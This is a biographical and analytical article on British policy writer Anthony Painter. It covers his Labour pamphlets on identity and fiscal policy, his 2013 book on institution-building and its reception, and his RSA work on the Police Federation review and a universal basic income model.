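# Anthony Painter: career and work, from political writing to the RSA and skills policy

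## Career outline and political work before 2013

Anthony Painter is a British policy researcher and writer who has worked in and around the centre-left since the end of the 1990s. Much of his writing is about how to give people more security, and more say over their working lives, when the state has little extra money to spend. He has worked on this as a Labour pamphleteer, as head of research at a large charity and as a policy director at the professional body for managers.

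Painter holds degrees from Cambridge and the London School of Economics, according to the Chartered Management Institute's notice of his appointment there (CMI, 2021). He served as vice chair of governors at Hackney Community College in London. His first jobs were in political consultancy. The European Forum Alpbach's conference profile, *Anthony Painter*, lists his posts up to 2013, and Ufi's *Anthony Painter* page covers the later ones.

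| Years | Post | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | Consultant | Westminster Strategy, a lobbying firm |
| 2000 | Project leader | Policy Network, a centre-left think tank |
| 2000–2002 | Director | Urbanity |
| 2002–2003 | Director, political division | The Communication Group, a public relations company |
| 2003–2008 | Founder and director | Jefferson Communications, his own firm |
| 2008–2013 | Researcher, writer and strategy consultant | Freelance |
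| To 2022 | Senior research posts, the last as Chief Research and Impact Officer | The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a London charity founded in 1754 that also does policy research |
| 2022–2025 | Director of Policy and External Affairs | CMI, the UK's chartered professional body for managers and leaders |
| From March 2025 | Director of Strategic Engagement | Ufi VocTech Trust, a charity that funds technology for adult vocational skills |

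Painter wrote alongside these jobs. According to a bookseller's note, he won the New Statesman prize for political writing in 2003, the year he set up his own firm. In 2009 he stood for Labour in the European Parliament election, and from 2010 he wrote regularly for the party's blogs.

### The argument inside Labour

Labour lost the general election of May 2010 after thirteen years in office, and the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats formed a coalition. Tony Blair and Gordon Brown had remade the party as New Labour, which was comfortable with markets and willing to spend the proceeds of growth on public services and tax credits for low earners. Views of that record within Labour depended a good deal on which parts of it people considered. Glasman, Rutherford and colleagues (2011), in *The Labour tradition and the politics of paradox*, credited New Labour with sustained redistribution and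 better public services. They also thought that the regional and productive economies had barely grown except where the public sector expanded, and that the party's membership had fallen as its members lost power.

Their book came out of four seminars in Oxford and London between October 2010 and April 2011. It was an early statement of Blue Labour, a current that stressed community, family and tradition over both state and market. Maurice Glasman, the academic most closely tied to the label, argued that Labour's values grew out of practices and were not abstractions such as freedom or equality. In his account, working people had learned reciprocity and solidarity by building and running co-operatives, mutual societies and unions. He thought Labour went wrong when it came to rely on the central state to deliver justice and let those practices lapse. Beech, a political scientist at Hull, described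 Blue Labour and the rival "Purple" tendency as two divergent futures for the party.

Labour was also arguing about the public finances. The financial crash of 2008 had pushed government borrowing up sharply, and the Conservatives blamed Brown for running deficits in the good years before it. His defenders thought this was inaccurate. *The reality of Gordon Brown's spending* (LabourList, 2011) pointed out that British firms had begun to hoard cash from about 2001, that public investment had filled the gap, and that debt had risen only from 29% to about 36% of national income before the crash. George Osborne, the coalition's chancellor, chose rapid cuts. Labour stood by the plan of its last chancellor, Alistair Darling, to halve borrowing by 2013–14, but had not made clear what it would do about the rest.

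### Movements and institutions

Painter's interest in how movements form predates the defeat. His book *Barack Obama: The Movement for Change* follows Obama from community organising on the south side of Chicago into the city's racially charged politics. The publisher's summary presents the presidential campaign as the latest expression of a longer movement for justice, whose earlier leaders included Martin Luther King, Robert Kennedy and Harold Washington, Chicago's first black mayor. A library record lists the book as 213 pages, published by Blackamber Inspirations in 2008, and booksellers had it on sale in January 2009. A 2020 Progressive Governance biography credits Painter with three books but names only *Left Without a Future?* (2013). The Obama book is presumably one of the other two.

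By September 2010, Painter was asking what a left-wing movement in Britain could be based on. *Monty Python and the threat to social democracy*, his column on the website LabourList, compared Europe's social democrats to the Monty Python knight who loses his limbs and insists he is winning. Social democrats accept a market economy and use the state and other institutions to make it fairer. Their parties in Germany, Sweden and Britain had all just done very badly, even though the financial crash was supposed to have discredited their opponents.

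Painter attributed this to the loss of three advantages the post-war left had enjoyed: the shared experience of depression and war, a clear programme of welfare and public services, and strong unions in the workplace. Manufacturing had fallen from over a third of British employment to about a tenth, and union strength was now concentrated in the public sector. Painter thought this affected more than wages, because people learn to pool risks and feel for strangers by belonging to collective institutions. Without them, people come to resent immigrants, welfare claimants and public employees, whom they suspect of free-riding.

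He concluded from this that the left had two options. It could practise "retail politics", occasionally winning on its opponents' terms and then losing the gains. Or it could extend democracy into the economy, give individuals real ownership of assets, and found new collective bodies such as guilds, mutuals, employee-owned firms or new kinds of union. These bodies would help people with problems they now face alone, such as keeping their skills current or building up savings.

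The 2013 book grew out of the column. Painter gave little support for the claim that most needed it, that the loss of institutions causes the resentment. His only evidence was that the two coincided. He also did not explain who would found the new institutions or why people would join them, given that the industrial workforce that had filled the old ones was gone.

### Who the voters were

Five months later, Lowles and Painter (2011) reported survey data on this resentment in *Fear and HOPE*. The polling company Populus had conducted the survey for the Searchlight Educational Trust, an anti-racism charity whose chief executive was Nick Lowles. Painter had already written a 2010 pamphlet for the think tank Demos on the political effects of changing demographics and attitudes. Populus asked 5,054 people 91 questions. According to Field, in *Searchlight on religion*, they were adults in England,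 interviewed online between 28 and 31 January 2011. The report sorted respondents into six "tribes".

| Group | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Confident Multiculturals | 8% | Mostly graduates and professionals; think Britain has gained from immigration |
| Mainstream Liberals | 16% | Similar, but less enthusiastic |
| Identity Ambivalents | 28% | Less secure; judge immigration by its effect on their prospects and neighbourhoods |
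| Cultural Integrationists | 24% | Older and better off; worry about national identity and integration |
| Latent Hostiles | 10% | Older, mostly without degrees; think immigration has harmed culture and services |
| Active Enmity | 13% | More often unskilled or unemployed; hostile to other ethnic and religious groups, and many accept violence |

Lowles and Painter claimed that this spectrum now ran alongside the older one of class and left versus right, and that class was not a proxy for it. The lowest social grade was spread across all six groups, with 30% in the Identity Ambivalents and 21% in Active Enmity. They saw the Identity Ambivalents as the swing group. This group made up 37% of Labour identifiers and 17% of Conservative ones, and its unease was largely economic. If living standards kept falling, some of its members might move straight to the hostile end of the spectrum.

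The report was a rebuke to Ed Miliband, Labour's new leader, who had just spoken of a "progressive majority" in Britain. Lowles and Painter counted 24% as solidly progressive, 47% as solidly the opposite and 28% as a mixture. Respondents thought by 60 to 40 that immigration had been bad for the country. They split almost evenly on diversity, and large majorities rejected political violence. The figures are evidence against a progressive majority on identity. They are much weaker evidence on whether one existed on tax or the health service, because the groups were defined largely by attitudes to culture and nation.

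The claim that people move between groups as their lives change also has a weakness. Half of those aged 25 to 34 were Identity Ambivalents, compared with 8% of those over 65, and Lowles and Painter took this as a sign of movement. They rightly offered it as a hypothesis, because a single survey cannot show whether people change as they age or whether the generations always differed.

In *Searchlight*, a comment for the Institute of Race Relations, Burnett criticised the poll's questions. One asked whether people would support a new party that wanted to defend the English, create an English parliament, control immigration, challenge Islamic extremism, restrict mosque-building and fly the flag on public buildings. The poll's best-known warning, that there was popular support for a non-violent English nationalist party, relies on answers of this kind. People who cared only about the English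 parliament could not say so, and the result probably overstates support for the whole programme. Burnett's larger complaint was that a study of attitudes leaves out the state's part in racism. That is accurate, but it is more an argument for a different study than a fault in this one. Lowles's organisation repeated the approach in *Fear and HOPE 2016* (Ford and Lowles, 2016), which used a new Populus poll of 4,015 people, this time without Painter.

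His reply to Glasman, "Keeping the family together", makes a similar point about class to the survey's, but without the numbers. Glasman had told Labour's history as the story of a family with a working-class father and an educated, professional mother. Painter liked the story, and agreed that people share risks and income only where they feel some common bond, and that in practice this bond had been nationhood: "Social democracy has been built one nation at a time." He thought the left's discomfort with the nation was fairly recent.

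Painter called the family "a Hackney family", after the inner London borough, and objected that it had no place for the varied middle class of suburbs, new towns and market towns, whose votes Labour needed. Another contributor, James Purnell, had already given the couple a New Labour son. Painter added the son's daughter, who was about to graduate in 2011. She was socially liberal and confident, and was finding that life would be harder than she had been promised. Painter argued that Labour would not win elections with an account of its tradition that meant nothing to her.

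Painter also worried that "reciprocity" and "solidarity" could become as vague as "fairness", used without committing anyone to anything. To prevent that, he wanted them tied to particular measures, including personalised welfare, workplace democracy, and capital for mutual enterprises in housing, utilities and finance. His views were close to Blue Labour's on what had been lost, but differed on whom the party should be talking to.

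### The public finances

Painter's most disputed work of the period was *In the Black Labour*, a five-page paper he wrote with Graeme Cooke, Adam Lent and Hopi Sen, which Policy Network published at the end of 2011. It argued for "fiscal conservatism", meaning a firm and public commitment to balance the government's books. Rentoul (2011), in *Labour wakes up, fuzzy and too late*, welcomed the paper and explained its title as a play on the fashion for colour labels such as Blue Labour.

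The argument that fiscal discipline serves social justice starts with winning office, because a party that voters do not trust with money gets no chance to pursue justice. Das (2011), in *Look Left*, quotes the paper's view that Labour's vagueness about the deficit "confirms the voters' worst suspicions". Debt also costs money, and Painter noted in *Sunday review* that on the projections of the time the government would be spending about as much on interest as on education by 2014–15. With less to spend, a Labour government would have to change how the market distributes income in the first place. Lent made this explicit in LabourList's *Six Short Responses to the Six Key Criticisms of Black Labour* (2011), writing that New Labour had spent freely and left the market alone, whereas the four authors wanted tight spending and an active state that used tax, regulation and new institutions.

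The paper did not support cuts in a slump and accepted that government must fill the gap while private demand is missing, as Sen pointed out in Progressive Britain (2012). Its concern was the period after the slump. One option it floated was a promise to reach a surplus by a fixed date, such as the end of a parliament. Ralphanomics' *In the Black Labour* (2011) quotes this option in order to attack it.

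Meagher (2011), in *When does a social democratic party stop being social democratic?*, accepted that Labour had to sound more serious about the deficit but denied that discipline and justice go "hand-in-hand". He argued that Labour had made society fairer mainly through public spending. New Labour had turned to private finance for schools and hospitals because public money could not pay for them in time, so the two aims had already come into conflict. Blair had also found that reforming the state was no easy substitute. Lent replied that state activism could achieve what spending used to, but he conceded that the paper was sketchy on this, which he put down to its length. The objection therefore stands against the paper, if not necessarily against the idea, because nobody had shown how much fairer regulation and new institutions could make society, or how soon.

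The economist Howard Reed made a different criticism in *White Flag Labour?*, a paper for the pressure group Compass. He warned, in Tax Research UK's summary, that by accepting Osborne's economics Labour would let the Conservatives dictate the terms of debate. Sen replied that Reed also wanted to close the deficit, but through higher taxes, and so agreed with the essential point. Reed responded in the comments beneath that if fiscal conservatism only meant getting borrowing down in the medium term, nobody in British politics opposed it, and the paper Sen was defending had nobody to argue against. Sen's best answer was that Labour had paid lip service to the aim but refused to say what it would cut or tax, or when.

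Painter disagreed with Cormac Hollingsworth, who had written on the blog Left Foot Forward that an opposition's job was to expose the coalition's failures, including the large errors of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster. Painter thought that a party with the mindset of opposition would stay in opposition. He also cited a Treasury calculation that Darling's plan would have meant an extra £100 billion of borrowing over the parliament. That figure is weaker than it looks, because it came from Osborne's own department and assumed that the economy of the previous 18 months would have been the same under Darling's plan, while Labour argued that slower cuts would have produced a better one. Painter partly conceded this, saying there was no way to know, and concluded that Labour should stop defending the plan and talk about the future.

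In June 2013 Sen and Painter returned to the argument in the New Statesman (2013), to accompany a second paper written with Lent. They wanted Labour to publish draft fiscal rules, have its spending plans tested independently, and drop its proposed VAT cut. They also called it unacceptable to take 80% of deficit reduction from spending cuts, a limit on austerity that the first round of the debate had lacked. In January 2014 Ed Balls, the shadow chancellor, promised a budget surplus. A hostile post, Tax Research UK's *White Flag Labour* (2014), traced the demand for a surplus back to Painter and his co-authors on the pamphlet. By that December Jonathan Todd, at Labour Uncut, was calling the paper's position party orthodoxy, though he had a similar programme of his own to promote. Labour lost again in May 2015, but the defeat is poor evidence on whether Painter's strategy would have worked,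 because he had argued for an early and robust change of position and the party had moved late.

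## Left Without a Future? (2013): argument and reception

In *Left Without a Future?*, Painter (2013) asked why the left had gained so little from the failure of the economic model that crashed in 2008. Part of his answer, which he had already given in the 2010 column, was that social democracy had depended on an industrial working class that Britain no longer had. He also argued against both of the economic policies then on offer and listed institutions that Labour could found.

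### Why the crash did not help the left

Painter thought the left had misjudged the public mood after the crash. In his view, voters were unsure which way to go and wanted security, but the left offered them risk and sounded very sure of itself. Voters also had little faith in the leaders of either main party. In a February 2012 YouGov poll, 42% said "neither of them" when asked which party had people of real ability leading it. Painter made an exception for Barack Obama, whom he admired for building alliances and accepting what gains he could get.

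Much of the first half of the book describes how British society had changed. Painter saw a country of "bubbles", "networks" and "tribes" in place of the old working class. Sage, who reviewed the book for a London School of Economics (LSE) blog while a doctoral student at Stirling, thought this analysis particularly strong. As in the column, he thought redistribution was hard to sustain without shared institutions.

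Painter rejected both austerity and what he called "vulgar Keynesianism". LabourList's *Left Without a Future?*, a review of the book, explains the latter as the idea that government can spend heavily in good times and has an excuse to spend even more in bad ones. Painter was drawing on Tamara Lothian and the philosopher Roberto Unger, who argued in IPPR's *Stimulus, slump, superstition and recovery* that neither approach came close to meeting the crisis. They wanted to change the institutions of the market economy, for example by giving smaller firms the credit, technology and knowledge that big business normally keeps to itself. Painter credited Obama's stimulus with keeping the United States out of a depression, and objected only to treating stimulus as a complete programme.

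His alternative was institution-building, or founding lasting bodies to spread skills, pay and power. He had tried out the idea in *The Sunday review*, writing about *Why Nations Fail*, in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries prosper when their political and economic institutions are open to many people and stop an elite from taking the proceeds. Painter complained that they had little to say to countries that were already rich. He thought Britain needed new bodies to develop skills, support wages and invest, and accepted that some would fail.

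The case for institutions over cash was partly about durability. The coalition had easily reversed many of New Labour's reforms and spending decisions, but the NHS and the minimum wage remained. Sage also reports the claim that redistribution had failed to deliver social justice, which is harder to accept. *Labour's Record on Cash Transfers, Poverty, Inequality and the Lifecycle 1997-2010* (2013), an LSE study, found that Labour had set out to raise the lowest incomes, not to reduce the highest, and that it spent a larger share of national income on benefits and tax credits for children and pensioners. If the highest incomes grew faster than the rest, that is weak evidence against transfers, because Labour had not intended them to prevent it. An essay in the Fabian Review (2013) criticised Blue Labour, whose objection to working-age benefits was more moral than Painter's. It warned that social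 security itself affects inequality, and that running it down could damage support for the rest of the welfare state.

Painter also preferred institutions for a reason that did not depend on how long they lasted. He took it from the economist Amartya Sen, who judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Alison McGovern, a Labour MP, explains the distinction between autonomy and agency in her review for Progressive Britain. A person has autonomy if she can use public services and is free from overbearing authority, and she has agency if she also has a real say in how her life turns out.

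A tax credit raises a low-paid care worker's income, but her employer still decides her wage, her hours and whether she gets any training. She gains agency, in this sense, when she has some part in those decisions. This doesn't settle the case for institutions, because savings also let a worker refuse a bad job, and Painter himself later argued for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone without a means test.

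### Work associations and the other proposals

The work association is the clearest example of what Painter had in mind. As LabourList's reviewer describes it, businesses, employees and local government in an area would set pay rates together, and the association would link them with schools, jobcentres and other public bodies.

If the care homes in a town pay badly, train nobody and lose their staff every few months, a home that raises wages on its own will have higher costs than its rivals. An association could set one rate for all of them, so that none undercuts the rest. Having to pay more would give employers a reason to want better-trained staff, and they already sit in the association with the people who run the local schools and jobcentre. The care worker's pay would rise without a benefit payment, and she or her representative would have had a say in it.

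Collin (2013), in *Left Without a Future? by Anthony Painter*, noted that Painter's proposals amount to "predistribution", although he never uses the word. The New Statesman defines predistribution as making outcomes more equal before government collects taxes or pays out benefits. Ed Miliband had adopted the word from the American political scientist Jacob Hacker and presented it as Labour's new agenda in September 2012, to some derision.

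Britain had tried something similar under the Trade Boards Act of 1909, which created boards of employers, workers and independent members to set wages. The Resolution Foundation describes the boards as a remedy for low-paid sectors with powerful employers and weak unions. According to the IEA's *Deregulating the labour market*, the Act covered four trades and 200,000 employees at first, and there were 55 boards by 1970. Each board covered a trade, whereas Painter's associations would each cover a place. That would probably suit care homes and shops better than factories, since a manufacturer whose wages rise in one town still competes with firms in other towns.

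Much would also depend on whether the rates bound firms that refused to take part. The old boards' rates had the force of law, and a voluntary rate would not solve the problem of undercutting. None of the reviewers reports an answer from Painter. In the academic review *Anthony Painter, Left Without a Future?*, Leggett (2014) called the work associations "surprisingly retro and underdeveloped". It is also unclear who would represent the employees. McGovern credits Painter with strong support for modern trade unions, but LabourList's reviewer found little about unions in the book apart from their decline.

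Local institutions also risked capture by councils. Painter had cited local enterprise partnerships as a good example of a local institution. Through them, councils, firms and voluntary groups decide how to spend investment funds in their area. Hatwal replied in *Sunday review on Thursday* that in many cases the council had in effect turned the partnership into one of its own departments. A work association would also bring councils and firms together, and could be taken over in the same way.

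The remaining proposals would also change what people earn and can do before the benefit system gets involved. Living wages would raise pay directly, and McGovern adds that better pay could reduce household debt. A government-backed investment bank would fund infrastructure and other long-term projects. University technical colleges, which already existed, are schools for pupils aged 14 to 19 with a university as a main sponsor. Their technical curriculum leads to further education or training at work.

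Painter also wanted a better-funded childcare system. openDemocracy's *Welfare debate marks opportunity to renew Beveridge's legacy* argues that government should fund early-years places directly instead of subsidising parents, because institutions are much harder to cut than cash. He wanted powers devolved to English cities and older regions such as Cornwall, as they had been to Scotland and Wales. Mayors and council leaders would ask for the powers they wanted, so these would vary from place to place.

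### The reviews

The two warmest reviews came from publications Painter regularly contributed to. He was a contributing editor to Progress, which published McGovern's review, and he reviewed books for Labour Uncut, which Hatwal edited. McGovern found the book optimistic because it treats new technology and social change as sources of opportunity as well as anxiety. Hatwal praised its breadth and recommended it as beach reading, but thought Painter should have said more about why the technical colleges worked so well when other new bodies did not. This is a serious gap because the book's remedy is to found more institutions.

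Painter had been urging Labour to be stricter about the deficit since *In the Black Labour*, but Sage said he gave remarkably little attention to how a government would fund so many new institutions. The objection applies more to childcare and colleges, which need public money every year, than to living wages and the rates that a work association set. Employers would pay for those, although the state is a large employer and would face part of the bill. The objection was fair by Painter's own standards, because in December 2012 he had praised the economist Jeffrey Sachs for including a costed plan that eliminated the primary deficit (borrowing before interest payments) and still invested in education and childcare.

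Sage also found no big idea connecting the proposals. LabourList's reviewer agreed that they did not form a coherent whole, and suspected this was because the book grew out of blog posts. Institution-building is presumably meant to be the big idea, but it covers a bank, a nursery, a pay board and a city mayor, which have no obvious connection.

Matthew Taylor, the RSA's chief executive, attended the book's launch and welcomed its emphasis on institutions. But he wrote in the RSA's *Do we need to be institutionalised* (2013) that such arguments often lack a definition of an institution and an explanation of why institutions bring out good behaviour. He suggested that institutions work when they balance individual initiative, hierarchy and solidarity, and fail when they can no longer adapt and one of these takes over, and he ended by asking for Painter's view. Taylor evidently liked the general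 approach, because in the RSA's *Seven steps out of the current crisis* (2013), from the same month, he urged people who shared his outlook to treat all social problems as partly institutional.

The most damaging objection came from LabourList's reviewer, who was broadly sympathetic. Painter preferred institutions because they endure. But the coalition had just abolished the Agricultural Wages Board, which set farm workers' pay and had both union and employer members, and the Co-operative Bank was about to leave mutual ownership. The reviewer concluded that new institutions need the power to resist being dismantled. State bodies should be backed by a referendum, and independent ones should build up their own strength, as the community organisers London Citizens had done by campaigning for a living wage.

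The Board closely resembled the work association, so its fate bears directly on Painter's main proposal. After John Major's government abolished the other wages councils in 1993, the Board was all that remained of a system begun in 1909. That system had lasted 84 years, a long time for any policy, which supports Painter's case. But some cash payments have lasted just as well, such as the state pension, which Britain has paid since 1909. A policy's survival may depend more on how many voters would miss it than on whether it is an institution or a payment. Few voters would miss a body that mainly served low-paid workers in one district.

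Leggett mainly complained that Painter wrote as if New Labour had never happened. Painter attacked the statist left and the neoliberal right, as the thinkers around Tony Blair had done in the 1990s, but did not ask how thirteen years of Labour government had shaped the society he was describing. The complaint is slightly overstated, because Painter did think New Labour's reforms had been too easy to reverse, defended Gordon Brown's handling of the crash and, as Collin noted with some scorn, counted the party's academy schools as successful institutions. But these are judgements about particular policies, and Leggett wanted to know how far New Labour had itself entrenched the economic model that failed. A book about why the left gained nothing from that failure should address that question.

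Leggett also thought the book's sociology was twenty years old, and compared it to "an over-excited Demos pamphlet circa 1995". In his view, Painter asserted the decline of class without engaging with the large literature on it. Painter had evidence from the 2011 *Fear and HOPE* survey, but its findings on identity do not show that class had stopped affecting people's pay. Leggett suggested that years of recession might be bringing back older social divisions. If so, Painter gave up on redistribution too early.

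Collin liked the proposals and wished Painter had spent more of the book on them and less on Obama. He disliked Painter's pragmatism. Painter had asked what would happen if people did not care for Labour's values and found talk of a good society "just plain bossy". Collin thought this hollowed out politics, and that a programme on the scale of Attlee's in 1945 needs a set of principles to justify it. McGovern understood Painter to be distinguishing between stating one's values and moralising at people.

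Her reading seems better, because agency is a principle that counts against even a generous benefit system if it gives claimants no say. Collin's point about persuasion is stronger. People would have to give up time to sit on a work association, and Painter's wariness of moral language makes it harder to see what would motivate them to do it.

### The 2014 post on institutions

Painter does not appear to have replied to his reviewers in print. Two months after publication, he turned to the Labour Party's organisation in *There are two futures for political parties. Only one will save Labour* (Progressive Britain, 2013). He called for primaries open to the party's supporters, more local influence over decisions and a low cap on individual donations, but doubted that much of this could be in place before the next election.

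Painter came closest to replying in a post for the RSA in July 2014, which divides politicians into technocrats and institutionalists. Technocrats start from the result they want and use the existing hierarchy to get it. If inequality is high, they pay tax credits, and if exam results are low, they set targets. Institutionalists ask how power works in the system that produces the inequality, and try to change how it works. Painter classed both Thatcherites and the "Fabian left" as technocrats, though he admitted that the label "Fabian left" was slightly unfair. His main example of an institutionalist was the Labour MP Jon Cruddas, who had lectured at the RSA the evening before, but he also named Jesse Norman and Douglas Carswell, who were both Conservatives.

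The post partly provides the definition Taylor had asked for. Painter wrote that an institution is about values, membership, association and co-operation, and that what goes on inside the building is what matters. He said that institutions shape how people behave, but he did not explain why they should shape it for the better. The definition also fits some of his own examples badly. The publisher's summary of the book lists the minimum wage among the left's lasting institutions, yet it has no members and is a rate that the state imposes on every employer. The Low Pay Commission, which recommends the rate and has members from business and the unions, fits the definition much better.

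Painter expected radical and conservative institutionalists to eventually disagree. Conservatives would defend the House of Lords because it had stood the test of time, while radicals would want to make it fit modern ideas of democracy. He hoped the tension would be creative, and saw "big wins" for both in restructuring the state. The post doesn't discuss how to pay for new institutions or how to stop a hostile government from closing them. An alliance between the two groups would not have helped with the second problem, since Conservatives who want to move power out of Whitehall may still want to abolish a wages board.

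## Leading research at the RSA: policing, basic income and learning

In 2013, the year his book called for new institutions, Painter began work on the Police Federation of England and Wales, which was in trouble. The Federation represents constables, sergeants and inspectors. Parliament created it in 1919, after relations between the police and the government broke down. Officers could not join an ordinary trade union or strike, and in return they got a body with a legal right to speak for them.

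### The Police Federation review

Steve Williams commissioned the review in December 2012, when he was about to become the Police Federation's chair. He was responding to concerns about the Federation's working practices and effectiveness, according to the Staffordshire Police Federation's *Police Federation Independent Review Update* (2014). Sir David Normington, a former permanent secretary at the Home Office, chaired a panel of six. Its members included a former head of the Trades Union Congress, the deputy head of the CBI, the employers' body, and a former chief inspector of constabulary. The RSA supplied the secretariat, which Painter directed with a staff of two. The panel described the recommendations as its own and nobody else's, so Painter can take credit for running the inquiry but not for what it recommended.

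The panel held 14 formal evidence sessions, visited Wales and all seven of the Federation's English regions, and received about 400 written responses. Ipsos MORI surveyed some 12,500 officers, of whom 91% wanted the Federation to change and, according to the RSA's summary, 64% were dissatisfied with its overall performance. Fewer than one in ten of the 133,000 members took part, and unhappy officers may have been more likely to respond, but that could hardly explain a majority of 91%.

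The final report, the RSA's *Police Federation Independent Review* (2014), describes a Police Federation divided by internal disputes during a period of cuts and reform. The Federation opposed the Winsor review of police pay when it could have negotiated, offered good ideas too late, and attacked the people behind the changes. It lost two of its three seats on the governing council of the new College of Policing because of infighting. It won a better deal on pensions than many expected, but failed to persuade its members that it had.

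The panel made 36 recommendations. All members would elect the national chair, and the Federation would abolish the separate committees for each rank. It would publish all its accounts, including the "No. 2" accounts that some branches held, and an outside group would check whether it was serving the public interest. Members would pay 25% less for a year, with the rank committees' reserves covering the difference.

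Delegates at the annual conference in May 2014 accepted the whole package in one vote. The Home Secretary also used the review against them, repeating Normington's view that the Federation had to change from "top to bottom" (Home Office, *Home Secretary's Police Federation 2014 speech*, 2014). The vote committed the Federation to reform, but the RSA (2014) expected the changes to take at least two years, and the Federation could not make all of them alone because its constitution was set out in legislation.

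LabourList's reviewer of Painter's book had wanted new institutions to have some protection against hostile governments. The Federation had more of this protection than almost any other body in Britain, because the law guaranteed its existence and enrolled every new officer automatically. This kept it going for 95 years but did not ensure that it stayed useful, and a body that recruits its members by law has less need to earn their trust. The panel still supported automatic membership, because any officer may face a complaint and need someone to represent them.

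### Posts at the RSA

Painter was the RSA's director of policy and strategy by December 2015, according to an RSA release that month. A year later he was director of its Action and Research Centre (ARC), the title he used in Painter (2016), *A universal basic income*, an editorial for the medical journal BMJ. By June 2020, according to his Progressive Governance biography, he was Chief Research and Impact Officer. Ufi says he led the RSA's programmes from 2016 to 2022. CMI announced his move in November 2021, so he presumably left early in 2022.

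ARC ran the RSA's research and policy work and tested some of the ideas in practice. Its three themes, according to a 2017 conference biography, were creativity and learning, the economy and manufacturing, and public services and communities. Painter's own research covered welfare, skills and the effects of technology, and his best-known work was on basic income.

### The basic income model

The RSA became interested in basic income because it disliked the existing benefits system, whose logic it called "arbitrary, coercive and short-sighted" (RSA, 2015). Jobcentres were sanctioning about 90,000 people a month, cutting or stopping their benefits for breaking a rule. Low earners could also lose up to 80p of each extra pound they earned to tax and withdrawn benefits. In *Creative citizen, creative state* (2015), Painter and Chris Thoung, an economist who had worked at the RSA, proposed replacing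 most of this system with an unconditional payment to each person. They adapted a scheme by the Citizen's Income Trust, a small charity that had studied the idea for decades, and used 2012–13 tax and benefit rates.

| Age | Per week | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4, first child | £82.50 | £4,290 |
| 0–4, other children | £65.13 | £3,387 |
| 5–24 | £56.25 | £2,925 |
| 25–64 | £71.00 | £3,692 |
| 65 and over | £142.70 | £7,420 |

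The payments would replace child benefit, tax credits, the main unemployment benefits, student grants and loans, and the state pension, though pensioners with larger entitlements would keep the difference. Housing benefit, council tax support and disability benefits would stay. Much of the money would come from abolishing the income tax personal allowance, worth £68bn in total, and the similar threshold for National Insurance, worth £23bn. A basic-rate taxpayer would then pay 32% on every pound earned, but would keep the full basic income as their earnings rose.

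The argument that the scheme would encourage work rests mainly on that 32%, but the figure leaves out low-paid tenants, who would keep their housing benefit and still lose some of it as their wages rose. Painter and Thoung recognised this problem and suggested a flat "Basic Rental Income" for all tenants, with a land value tax to cover any shortfall, but they had not modelled it.

The proposal would also have a net cost of £9.8bn to £16.4bn a year, or about 1% of national income. The Trust's original scheme would fall £6.5bn short, and higher payments for under-fives and protection for most people earning less than £75,000 would add between £6.3bn and £10bn to that. A 50% tax rate on the highest incomes would raise between £0.1bn and £3bn to offset this.

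Painter and Thoung pointed out that the government had just found £19.5bn for three tax cuts during austerity. This shows that a government can find such a sum if it wants to, but not that basic income is the best use of it. A newspaper editorial, which the Citizen's Income Trust reproduced, asked whether the NHS, schools or childcare would make better use of the money. It is surprising that Painter, a co-author of *In the Black Labour*, left that question open.

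### Who would gain and who would lose

In one of the report's examples, a lone parent with a child under five works 20 hours a week in 2020 on the legal minimum wage, forecast to be £9.30 an hour. She would earn about £9,700 a year and keep about £6,600 after paying 32% in tax and National Insurance. Her own basic income and her child's, adjusted for inflation, would add about £9,000. Painter and Thoung put her total at £15,635, which is £2,155 more than the £13,480 she would have under Universal Credit, the government's new combined benefit.

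A couple with two children, one of them under five, would gain £8,629 if one parent worked full time and the other 20 hours, both on the minimum wage. The gain is so large because basic income goes to each adult separately, while Universal Credit depends on the household's joint income. The comparison makes the scheme look slightly better because it uses Universal Credit after the cuts that George Osborne had planned. Painter and Thoung acknowledged that he had "inadvertently" made basic income easier to achieve.

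The clearest losers would be people on high incomes, who would pay a new charge from £75,000 upwards. Some poor families might also lose, because the annual payment for a first child would fall by £1,365 when the child turned five. The lone parent in the example would still be £610 better off, but one without a job would have no wages to make up the difference. Painter and Thoung accepted that poor lone parents with children over five could lose, and suggested letting them claim a temporary top-up.

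Basic Income News' *Review of the RSA report on universal basic income* (2016), though friendly, objected that this would require officials to check who was living with whom, a practice basic income was supposed to end. The reviewer preferred a separate benefit for lone parents, with its own rules. That would protect the principle of basic income, but officials would still have to check living arrangements.

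### The argument with Karen Buck

In *Anthony Painter and Karen Buck debate the merits of a basic income*, Buck, a Labour MP on the work and pensions committee, raised a more basic doubt about whether a benefits system could do without any duty to look for work. She cited evidence from the policy writer Declan Gaffney on lone parents, who until 2008 could claim benefits without seeking a job. After the government began to require it, their employment rate rose from 57% to 61% outside London and from 45% to 57% in London by 2014. She also thought that housing and disability costs varied too much for any flat payment, and that allowing for them would bring back means tests.

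In the debate, Painter argued that the state had itself become coercive and that the costs of his model were manageable. A comment beneath it, apparently also his, agreed that much wider reforms were needed and called basic income "simply a foundation stone". Neither passage deals with the lone parents. He came closer to doing so in the 2015 report, which covers five American and Canadian experiments with guaranteed incomes between 1968 and 1980. Men in the experiments worked between half an hour and four hours less a week. Wives and single mothers reduced their hours by more, and Painter and Thoung asked whether anyone should be greatly concerned if some women chose to spend more time with their families.

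The two sides largely agreed on the facts about lone parents, the group Buck had picked. Her figures fit the experiments reasonably well, though they do not prove that the new duty caused the rise, because other things changed between 2008 and 2014. The two sides disagreed about whether a lone parent staying at home is a failure of policy. Painter thought caring was a contribution like any other, and much of his argument depends on that view.

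Another critic, Chris Goulden of the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, wrote in a post quoted by the Citizen's Income Trust that basic income increases poverty "unless modified beyond recognition". Two supporters of basic income, writing in Prospect's *There's no mistake a universal basic income would work*, had found in simulations that replacing the whole benefits system would either cost too much or leave too many people worse off. They favoured a smaller payment on top of existing benefits, costing £8bn.

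Painter's main reply to the International Monetary Fund and critics such as the economist John Kay was *Pathways to Universal Basic Income* (Painter, Thorold and Cooke, 2018). Kay, who wrote *The basics of basic income* (2017), thought the policy would favour the middle classes. *Pathways to Universal Basic Income* argued that models of basic income leave out what people do differently once they feel secure, and that only trials could measure it. The point about models is fair, but the RSA's own household comparisons left out the same effects. Asking for trials was also reasonable, and Painter had been calling for one in a British city since 2015.

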